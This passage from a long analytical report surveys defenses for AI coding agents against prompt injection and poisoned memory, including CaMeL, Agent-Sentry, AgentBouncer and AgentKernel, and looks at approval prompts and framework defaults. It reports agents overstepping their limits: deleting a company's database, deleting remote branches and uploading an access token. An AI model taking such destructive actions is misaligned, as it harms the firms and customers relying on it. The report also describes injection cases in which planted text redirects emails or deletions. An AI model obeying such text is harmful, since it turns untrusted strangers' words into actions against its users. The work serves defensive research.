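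Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, but soon added an objection to the post. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public issues and edits a firm's public help pages could delete those pages. Meta has since reworded the diagram. If the help pages counted as a sensitive system, nearly everything worth protecting would too, and most agents that read outside text and change things would need supervision.

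The rule also applies to one session at a time, while the customer's sentence passed through two. The first session could read the issue and look at the archive but could change only its own notes. The second could delete files but could not read anything directly from strangers. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, unless the harness treats the saved note as untrustworthy input. To do that, the harness would need a record of where the note's content came from, which the agent failed to keep.

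An agent with a permitted pair can also cause harm without reading any hostile text. The agent that empties the "scratch" folder because of its old note has only B and C, so the rule lets it run unsupervised. The same seems true of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, so these cases fall outside its purpose. The rule therefore cannot replace narrower tokens or checking the folder again before emptying it.

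### When every step is allowed

Most guards approve or block one action at a time, which fails when each action is acceptable but the sequence is not, as in the GitHub attack. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests. Each may pass its own security check, but together they can send an internal document to an outside server. The paper also cites earlier tests in which each prompt in a sequence was rated less than 2 percent harmful, but the full sequences succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across eight models.

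A guard can forbid such a sequence if it tracks data from one call to the next. In a *ToolGuardian* (2026) case study, an agent may query a database and may update a GitHub project, but it may not update the project after querying the database, because the update could include database records.

Other sequences do harm without moving data. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and repeatedly takes a little from the share reserved for public safety. Each change passes the local checks, but together they prevent the service from recovering within the required time. In a second example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges. Each is justified, but the hospital as a whole breaks its rule on how long to observe patients. Neither case involves an attacker, a false statement or a missing label.

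The invoice project could fail in the same way. Suppose the firm must keep at least one copy of every invoice and has an archive and a backup. Deleting either one is acceptable while the other exists, but a guard that checks each request without a record of the other may approve both. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a system should check the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions and the state it produces, against written rules. Their vision paper sets out the problem and a direction for research but does not measure a solution.

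Some violations don't show up even in a complete record of one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that for one class of policy, a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will detect no violations, because each run is compliant by itself. For example, one run might send an accountant a list of invoice numbers with customer names, and another might send the same numbers with the amounts owed. If the firm doesn't allow the accountant to learn who owes what, only a monitor that compares the two runs can detect the violation.

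A trajectory check can also stop harm when the cause is unknown. If the archive held the only copies of last year's invoices, a rule that one copy must remain would block the subagent's deletion, no matter who wrote the sentence in the issue. But someone has to write that rule beforehand, and Lotfi and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks contain no concrete policy to test against.

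## What checking requires and what it costs

No matter how a false sentence reaches an agent, it usually does harm only when the agent makes a tool call. One check at that point could therefore cover several kinds of input, if it can trace where the call's contents came from and has a rule to apply. Researchers have built such checks in several ways since 2023. The checks stop many attacks, but they also reduce the number of tasks agents finish, take extra time, or require someone to write rules.

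### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes requests between them and stores the results as variables.

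Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch the email and receives only the name of the variable that holds it, VAR1. It then has the quarantined model summarize VAR1, receives the name of the variable that holds the summary, VAR2, and has the controller display VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. PerMIT's handles apply the same idea to memory.

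The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's output only when ordinary code can validate it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed list of categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and awkward to use, and because a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

The pattern also has a gap he had not noticed. It protects the choice of tool calls, but not the values that go into them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can put their own address there. The privileged model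 still chooses the right tool and document, but sends the document to that address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model of such agents.

### One email task in CaMeL

DeepMind's CaMeL keeps the two models and labels the values that pass between them. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

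1. **Planning.** The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. **Fetching.** A custom interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. **Extraction.** The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that this address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
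4. **Checking.** Before each call, the interpreter applies a policy. Fetching email is always allowed, but sending it requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker wrote that last email, gave their own address as Bob's and added an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The instruction has no effect, because the program was complete before either model read the email. The false address reaches the last step, where the policy blocks it. But the policy would also block Bob's real address if it were new. Taint tracking, which means labelling data and carrying the labels along, can show where an address came from but not whose it is.

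A blocked call can still leak information. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and tries to send the reply to the attacker. If the attacker can see the contents of the refused request, they can still learn about the notes. Showing the attacker only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

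### Tasks lost and time added

AgentDojo tests agents on banking, travel, office and Slack tasks, with instructions planted in the data the agents read. In a passage Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" this benchmark. But an agent can get a high security score while no longer completing many of its tasks.

*Agent-Sentry*, which proposes a competing defense, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn together. CaMeL blocked 99.3 percent of attacks, the most of any defense compared, but let only 31.0 percent of the legitimate work through. A run took 26.6 seconds on average, about six times as long as with the other defenses. *Agent-Sentry* also cites AgentDyn's finding that CaMeL completed none of that benchmark's open-ended tasks. If CaMeL also completed none of them in *Agent-Sentry*'s test, it averaged about 54 percent on the four AgentDojo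 agents, because the 31.0 percent is an average over those four and three from AgentDyn. These results come from a competitor and depend on the policies it gave CaMeL.

A large loss is still plausible, because CaMeL has to plan before it reads. Qu and colleagues note that this severely restricts an agent when its decisions depend on what its tools return. A coding agent is usually in this position. In the invoice example, the agent cannot know which file to change until it searches the code, or what to try next until the tests have run.

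Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden, along with the problem of too many approval requests. One response is to deliberately accept a less capable agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several restrictive designs to ten kinds of application. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that these designs give up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks in return for security. The loss is small for a firm that only wants an agent to sort incoming invoices, but large for a programmer who wants a general assistant.

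### Later systems with labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives data two labels. The integrity label shows whether untrusted text may have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label shows who may read it. One rule allows a tool call only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to make it. A second rule requires that the recipients be allowed to read the data, and also blocks messages that contain untrusted links. The strict version of FIDES requires a call to satisfy both rules, while the permissive version requires only one, so that a user can deliberately send a private file to an outsider. The first rule doesn't check the labels on the call's arguments, so the permissive version could let the false address for Bob through if the agent had decided to send the reminder before anything untrusted reached it.

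*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that a plan controlled by such labels cannot get past the label checks in the tool library, even if an attacker fully controls the planning model. This guarantee holds only if the library's developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check before every sensitive operation. It is weaker for plans that "endorse" untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. Two attacks succeeded in the tests, both through an endorsement. The planner decides on endorsements before it sees untrusted data, so an attacker cannot ask for one, but nothing prevents the planner from endorsing too much.

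*SPA* (2026) extends planning in advance to agents that keep values between requests. Any output from its quarantined model inherits the restrictions on everything the model read, much as in the rule Xu and colleagues proposed for memories.

All these systems depend on someone's judgment about each tool. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorted 69 AgentDojo tools by hand, based on their descriptions: 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write something or act on the outside world, and one fetches web pages and could leak data through the address it requests. The 44 run without further checks, on the reasoning that a read planted by an attacker does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. Every firm would have to repeat this work for its own tools. The sorting also relies on honest descriptions, and the malicious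 tools in the *MalTool* study had innocent ones.

### A definition of correct behavior

It is hard to tell what a set of checks misses without a definition of a correct run. In May 2026, Qu and colleagues proposed a definition modeled on compiler correctness. An agent would be correct if its actions carry out what the user intended, just as a compiler is correct if the program it produces does what the source code prescribes. They call this property intent-to-execution integrity, and it requires all four of their integrity conditions to hold at once.

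The argument that four conditions are enough is based on what an agent can do at each step: reason about data, construct a tool call or execute one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. Instruction integrity and data flow integrity protect the choice of tool and the values it receives, and tool integrity protects the execution.

Judgment is the hardest of these to define. Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added material that does not change the right answer. Judgment integrity then requires

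J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where ⊕ means that someone has inserted δ into d. For example, a paper that praises itself should get the same score from a reviewing agent as it would without the praise. One can test this when the right answer is known. It is less clear what the condition requires when a restaurant describes a spicy dish as mild. The dish hasn't changed, but a perfect reasoner with only the menu would be misled too.

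In their position paper, Qu and colleagues rated 11 existing defenses from their designs, without building or testing a system. None met all four conditions. They rated the six general defenses as giving no protection against dishonest tools and the five made for OpenClaw as giving partial protection, mostly by confining what a skill can reach. Neither group is enough alone, because a correctly chosen call can run a malicious skill, and a well-confined skill can run for the wrong reason.

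### Agent-Sentry: limits learned from past runs

*Agent-Sentry* learns from an agent's earlier legitimate runs instead of using handwritten policies. It is designed to ensure that each action resembles something the agent has properly done before. It records where every value in a tool call came from and applies up to three checks before an action.

1. A classifier examines the sequence of calls and the sources of their values, without reading the retrieved text. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on as ambiguous.
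2. For an ambiguous action, ordinary code looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from past runs. It also checks whether they came from a trusted source this time.
3. If this does not settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

One benchmark case shows why the source of an address matters. Some users ask the agent to email a colleague named Lily. In an attack, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells the agent to email Lily. A fixed list of approved recipients lets the attack through if it includes Lily and blocks the legitimate emails if it doesn't. Agent-Sentry can detect that her address came from a tool's output, and the language model finds no request from the user to email anyone.

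The researchers replayed 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, including 2,081 successful attacks. They also tested Agent-Sentry on 670 runs of the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. They compared it with other systems, including Progent, which applies written rules to tool calls.

| Defense | Legitimate runs allowed, own benchmark | Attacks blocked, own benchmark | Legitimate runs allowed, original tasks | Attacks blocked, original tasks |
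|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based classifier | 89.3% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | not tested | not tested | 31.0% | 99.3% |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for the original tasks, with 95.1 percent of legitimate runs allowed and 94.3 percent of attacks blocked. But the researchers got those figures by testing the rules on the same runs they had fitted them to, while the table shows results on runs that Agent-Sentry had not seen. When they fitted the learned classifier only to their own benchmark, it still blocked 90.9 percent of attacks on the original tasks but allowed just 64.4 percent of legitimate runs. If an agent's users often ask for something new, Agent-Sentry would therefore often stop legitimate runs.

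Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. It compares some of these reports with the retrieved text, which the researchers say reduces this reliance but doesn't remove it. The rule-based version allows any action that matches none of its rules, even though the aim is to stop whatever falls outside past behavior. A forged invoice that looks real, with the attacker's account number in the usual place, may pass all three checks.

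### AgentBouncer: checking what the tool does

Checking a tool call cannot reveal what the tool's code does once it is running. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. In the paper's example, a tool called validate_patch correctly checks a code change and then silently deletes a file of group passwords. The call and its result look normal. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion, the tool finishes its real job, and the agent completes its task.

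Even a simple command makes many system calls, so asking a language model about each would take too long. AgentBouncer first checks each request against 60 preset rules that allow ordinary operations and against its own earlier decisions. The rest go to a language model, the arbiter, which refuses anything unsafe and requires more certainty about safety when a request seems less necessary for the task. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, of which only 7.8 needed the arbiter.

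Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real bug-fixing tasks. They delivered each goal in four separate ways, through a planted instruction, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine and a poisoned code repository, which made 340 attacks. The agent and the arbiter both used GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares AgentBouncer with four other defenses.

| Defense | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
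|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| DRIFT | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a safety model | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |

In these tests, DRIFT stopped about two thirds of the planted instructions but none of the other attacks, as one would expect of a defense that monitors only the tool calls. It did much better in the PIPES tests, where every attack arrived in a tool's response. Joos and Pradel also had to adapt it to an agent that can run any command, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair. AgentSentinel detected the deletion by validate_patch, but the file was gone by the time it killed the program.

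AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent in model costs to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. Most of the 36 successful attacks involved actions that looked harmless on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Attempts to write malicious code into a startup file succeeded 5 times in 20, because the arbiter can check which file a program writes to but not what it writes. The attacks were not designed to fool the arbiter, and an attacker who tried to do so might succeed more often.

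Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without the arbiter, refusing everything the preset rules did not cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2 percent of its tasks. AgentBouncer is therefore usable only with the arbiter, which someone might deceive.

### What these designs still trust

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose to put all such checks into one layer, which controls an agent's identity, incoming text, memory and actions. The agent can reach its model, tools and storage only through three adapters that this layer controls. Its permissions are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

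effective permissions = developer's ∩ operator's ∩ context's,

where ∩ keeps only what is on every list. An operator who grants too much therefore cannot exceed what the developer allowed.

AgentKernel labels each saved memory item separately, based on the passages that support it. Suppose a session contains a user's public preference, a private email and a public web page. If every item saved from the session got the worst label of each kind, all of them would be marked untrusted and secret, and the agent could hardly use any. Labeling items separately keeps more of the memory usable, but an attacker who obscures the boundaries between passages may get an untrusted claim saved with a more trusted label than it should have. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on the controls over actions to limit the damage. They present a design without experiments and have not mechanically verified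 its guarantees.

They do state what the design takes for granted, which makes it possible to compare it with the others.

| Design | What it still trusts |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user and any text they paste in, the planning model, the interpreter, the tools' code, the policy author |
| Agent-Sentry | The user, the harness, the tools' code, the past runs it learned from, the model's reports of where values came from |
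| AgentBouncer | The user, the harness, the operating system, the company that runs the model, the author of the preset rules, the arbiter's judgment |
| AgentKernel | The registry that signs agents' identities, the kernel and its adapters, the host operating system |

The narrower defenses rely on similar assumptions. PIPES depends on developers to specify who controls each field, MemLineage on its signing keys, and a credential broker on whoever writes its rules.

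### Thompson's compiler

One could object that these designs only move trust from one place to another. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, gave the classic form of this argument in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that adds a secret password to the login program when compiling it. When the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both tricks into the new compiler. Once the altered compiler is in use, its author can delete the tricks from its source code. The secret password will still work, but anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that you cannot fully trust code you did not write yourself.

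The argument applies here. Whoever writes CaMeL's interpreter, or holds the key that signs agents' identities for AgentKernel, could do what Thompson's compiler author did, and a further program to check them would need an author too. No design can remove trust completely, but some places to put it are worse than others. To exploit an unprotected agent, a stranger may only need to open an issue in a public tracker. To exploit CaMeL's interpreter, they would have to change a program that few people can edit and that behaves the same way every time someone tests it. A firm that lists its assumptions can also notice when one of them fails. If an agent finds a stray token outside AgentKernel's adapters, as the PocketOS agent did in an unrelated file, the firm knows that the design's guarantees no longer hold.

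The gain depends on what goes on the list. An interpreter is ordinary code, but AgentBouncer's arbiter is a language model, and testing it gives only a success rate. Zou and colleagues say they do not claim that the trusted part of AgentKernel is small. Concentrating trust can also make a failure worse. A poisoned note misleads one agent, but someone who stole the registry's signing key could forge an identity for any agent that relies on it.

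### When the user asks the agent to follow outside text

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions. If the programmer tells it to do what a ticket says, an agent that ignores every instruction in the ticket also disobeys the programmer. A label that marks the ticket as a customer's words is still correct, but the agent can no longer decide what to do from the label alone.

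This is a problem for all of these defenses. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before the ticket is read, so the program can fetch the ticket but cannot include the steps in it. A plan that endorsed the whole ticket would allow anything in it. The language model in Agent-Sentry treats a command in retrieved text as a sign of attack, but here the commands are what the user asked for. AgentBouncer's arbiter uses the user's task as its guide. In Joos and Pradel's tests, attacks with instructions placed in the task description succeeded 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for other attacks.

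A milder form of delegation is very common. In a typical AgentDojo request, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the agent takes the account number and the amount from the file. *Agent-Sentry* treats this as a weakness of the benchmark, arguing that real users would state at least one of these details. That may be too optimistic, since "pay the attached invoice" is an ordinary request.

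Qu and colleagues' definition allows for delegation. If a user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorized "within the delegated scope". Qu and colleagues do not say how to determine that scope. A bread recipe clearly doesn't cover sending email, but a ticket in a software project could be about almost anything.

So someone has to set the scope before the agent reads the ticket. The programmer could allow edits to the project's source files and test runs in a sandbox without network access, and forbid deletions and access to customer data. The agent could then follow the customer's steps within those limits, and a narrow token and the sandbox would enforce the limits whatever the customer wrote in the ticket. This would protect the invoice archive, but it wouldn't block a customer's request for code that always rounds their own bills down, because the programmer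 delegated editing the code. Someone still has to review the change before the firm uses it.

The ticket may also change after the programmer has approved it. A stranger could add a comment an hour later, just as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* edited the server rules after Ash had agreed to follow them. The harness could store a hash of the approved ticket and ask for approval again if the text changed. That would work only if the programmer had read the ticket, which is part of the work they were trying to delegate.

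## Why agents are still built this way

Designs such as CaMeL and AgentBouncer show that developers could check much more than they do. The resources that checks require are part of the reason developers omit them, but some of the missing checks would require few, and competing products leave out different ones. The other explanations concern old operating systems, training, default settings, tired users, unclear responsibility and research habits. Many builders argue that checking every input would be the wrong goal.

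### Access inherited from the user

Like most programs, a coding agent starts with its user's access rights. The designers of these access controls expected users to behave predictably, as the security newsletter Resilient Cyber also points out. If a customer's issue contained an order to delete the archive, a programmer would normally ignore it, so the designers didn't have to protect the file system or the cloud service from a reader who might obey it.

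This explains how agents got their access, but not why they still have it. macOS and Linux already had ways to confine a program, and both Codex and Claude Code can now use them. Windows took more work. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, OpenAI's team found in September 2025 that Codex had no sandbox on Windows, and looked for a compromise between free access and severe restrictions.

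Usefulness is probably the better explanation today. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide for software developers, includes a setting that lets sandboxed commands reach every Unix socket on the machine. Programs use these sockets to exchange data with other programs on the same machine, such as a database. makandra considers the risk acceptable because the agent could not run the project's tests in the sandbox without this access.

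### What training rewards

Models may also learn to trust their tools during training. Suppose a company trains an agent on tasks in which every tool returns correct results, and rewards it for finishing. Checking a result would take time and never change the outcome, so the agent would learn not to check. This is plausible, but companies publish little about their training tasks, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the tools in them fail.

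In Kraishan's tests, agents noticed explicit tool errors far more often than plausible wrong values. Training on truthful tools could cause this gap, but the evidence is indirect, and the gap could also arise because plausible wrong values are harder to spot. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving one copy occasional false tool results, and comparing how often each copy checks its tools' results.

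Training seems to influence when an agent stops to ask. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes placing Claude in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, although Anthropic gives no comparison with a model that lacked this training. The training situations concern what the user wants, so an agent that asks good questions about that may still trust a sales table that is missing half its rows.

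### What is switched on

Coding agents differ a good deal in their default settings. The table compares four agents, based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The Codex and Claude Code sandbox settings date from June 2026.

| Agent | On by default | Optional or left open |
|---|---|---|
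| Codex, on the user's machine | Sandbox that limits writing to the project and blocks network access | Automatic review of approval requests, activity logs for the firm |
| Claude Code | Approval of risky actions, now usually by a classifier | Sandbox for shell commands |
| Cursor | Sandbox for shell commands when possible, classifier for other calls | Keeping the agent from reading files outside the project |
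| Gemini CLI, default macOS sandbox profile | Limits on writing files | Limits on network access |

Codex shows that a company can ship a coding agent with network access off. Claude Code's sandbox is weaker even when the user turns it on. By default, sandboxed commands can still read files that hold cloud keys, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands without it. But Codex also relies on labels it doesn't check. It always asks before calling an outside tool that is labeled destructive, but a malicious developer can leave the label out.

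Firms that build their own agents often start from a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop, tool handling and sometimes memory. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited three such frameworks against six protections.

| Protection | LangChain Agents | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check between planning and acting | Optional | Absent | Optional |
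| Limits on each session's tools | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Validation of what enters memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checks wherever data passes between stages | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Authenticated messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring while the agent runs | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of the 18 combinations was on by default; ten were optional and eight were absent. Two people scored the frameworks separately and agreed well, but some scores are debatable. The OpenAI framework failed on memory because it has no memory layer of its own, and it got partial credit for authentication although it doesn't verify signatures. The researchers accessed the documentation in 2025, so the frameworks may have changed since. They conclude that more autonomous frameworks have fewer protections, but three frameworks are too few to show this.

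Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common framework defaults confuse giving an agent a tool with authorizing each use of it. *AgentWall* (2026) similarly criticizes frameworks that expose tools without controlling their use. Of the agent harnesses surveyed in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 17 percent had no isolation and 40 percent kept no log of security events.

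Framework developers may not know which actions a particular firm wants to allow, which is a good reason not to ship a finished policy but doesn't justify allowing everything. A framework could refuse all tool calls until the firm lists the ones it needs, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. Strict settings can work well when they cover every route to a sensitive action, as they did for three agents in the TrustProbe tests.

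### Approval prompts

Before it had a classifier, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

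If 97 percent of the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve 97 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of how carefully people check. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

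The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product. These two facts don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline supports the idea that people stop reading.

But users did reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, yet they suggest that people pay attention when they can judge a request. A single command is hard to judge. For example, a request to upload a file looks the same whether the address came from the programmer or from a customer's issue, so even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge it.

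Anthropic changed what it asks users to approve and how often it asks. In Plan Mode, the user approves a whole plan before work begins. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode started as a preview in March and became generally available in July. In August, Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans.

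1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a fast filter marks anything doubtful.
3. A slower review reasons about each marked action and either allows or blocks it.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, so text planted in those results cannot influence it directly. But it also often can't determine where a value came from. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified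 the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The first step also lets some harmful edits through. If a customer uses an issue to persuade the agent to edit the code so that it always rounds that customer's bills down, the edit never reaches the classifier because it stays inside the project. Anthropic skips such edits because people can review them later through version control, but this helps only if someone reviews them.

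### Who is supposed to check

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes agent security as a responsibility shared among five groups.

| Group | Role in the brief |
|---|---|
| Developers | Anticipate how people will use their models, assess risks, keep working on defenses against injection and memory poisoning |
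| Deployers | Use sandboxes, narrow access, validation, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply components for others to integrate |
| Outside services | May be able to detect how much authority an agent has |
| Users | Choose the agent's tasks and permissions |

The third group has no security duty in this list, yet elsewhere in the brief the Forum calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, verification and enforcement. In the invoice example, the model's developer could expect the harness to record who made a claim, the harness's developer could expect the firm to limit the token, and the firm could expect the model to recognize a suspicious note.

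The MemoryTrap case shows how this leads to disputes. Cisco reported the rewriting of Claude Code's memory as a weakness, while Anthropic called it intended behavior and left users to vet what they install. Both positions are reasonable, but together they leave the checking to users who may not know the memory file exists. Anthropic later reduced the weakness by giving saved memories less authority, without accepting that it was a flaw.

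By June 2026, Cursor's documentation drew a similar line, describing the classifier and the allowlist (the list of commands that run without asking) as best-effort guardrails and not as hard security boundaries, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). The warning is fair, but it leaves users responsible for finding a real boundary elsewhere. In January, the security firm Pillar Security had disclosed a flaw in how Cursor handled its allowlist. Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another, describes the flaw as proof that dangerous commands do not always produce a prompt. Users also can't always tell which checks are active. One user reported in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that in a February version of Cursor, the allowlist still looked active in a mode that ignored it.

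Sharing responsibility is normal in computing, and it works when each party can see whether the others have done their part, but buyers of agents mostly can't. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standardized way to compare how well agents resist injection. A company that makes its agent stop more often therefore annoys its customers and can't prove the benefit. The developer DeepakNess at first welcomed the optional sandbox in Google's coding tool Antigravity, then called it "annoying as hell" because it kept asking him to run a command.

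Companies don't always profit from removing checks, and commercial pressure seems to favor checks that users don't notice. Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the extra text the classifier processes. It also promotes auto mode with the claim that business users who adopt it submit about 25 percent more code changes, although those users may have been more productive anyway.

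### Research on one input at a time

Researchers also tend to secure one input and assume that the others are sound. CaMeL, for example, trusts the tools' code, and MemLineage trusts the harness. Hossain and colleagues' own memory check also relies on an input it doesn't verify, the label giving each new entry's source, and it applies its strictest rules only to entries labelled as external. If an agent restates an outsider's claim in its own words, and the harness labels the result as the agent's, those rules don't apply. The researchers also offer a proof that a policy check and a memory check together prevent lasting harm from a single poisoned entry. But the proof assumes the hard part, which is that the memory check rejects every hostile entry.

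Testing one defense at a time makes sense because an experiment that varied the content, the tools and the memory together could not show which defense had helped. Problems arise when a firm installs one of these defenses and treats the assumptions behind it as facts about its own system.

### The builders' case

Many people who build agents would say that the explanations so far treat a sensible choice as a failure. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of security, makes this case in *Zero risk isn't the job*. He argues that a firm should aim for risks it understands and has limited. If it forbids agents, he says, its employees will use them anyway, with no monitoring and usually no way to switch them off. He would ask four things about each agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and for whom, how much damage it could cause, and whether anyone would see it happening.

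Constrained agents accomplish less, as CaMeL's low completion rate showed, but limiting damage can be much less burdensome than checking every input. Clinton calls a list of permitted network destinations the strongest control against injection, because an agent that follows injected instructions still can't send data to a destination off the list. He also recommends keeping credentials outside the environment where the agent runs.

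One can put the economic argument as a simple condition. Let p be the chance of a harmful event in one task, L the loss it would cause, r the share of such events that a check prevents, and c the cost of the check per task. The check pays for itself if

p × L × r > c.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a task. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour has to wait, c is about $0.78. Suppose that one task in 100,000 leads to a loss of $100,000, and that the check prevents 90 percent of such losses. The check saves an average of $0.90 per task, slightly more than it costs. If narrower access has already reduced the possible loss to $10,000, the check saves only $0.09 and is no longer worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how limits on damage can make further checks uneconomical. The result also depends on whose losses count, since the rental firms and their customers also suffered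 when PocketOS lost its database.

Some recorded cases support the builders. The PocketOS incident involved no attacker, and a token with narrower permissions or a delay on deletions would have helped more than inspecting what the agent read. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where agents deleted a project's remote branches, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to models that took too much initiative.

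Attacks through planted instructions also seem to be getting harder. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09 percent succeeded with auto mode's safeguards off, so most of the resistance must have come from the models. But the attackers had optimized their texts against an older model, so the test doesn't show how well attacks adapted to the newer ones would work.

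The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful injection can leave a log of ordinary, authorized requests, and many harnesses keep no security log. Google searched public web pages and found few dangerous instructions, but the number of malicious ones was growing.

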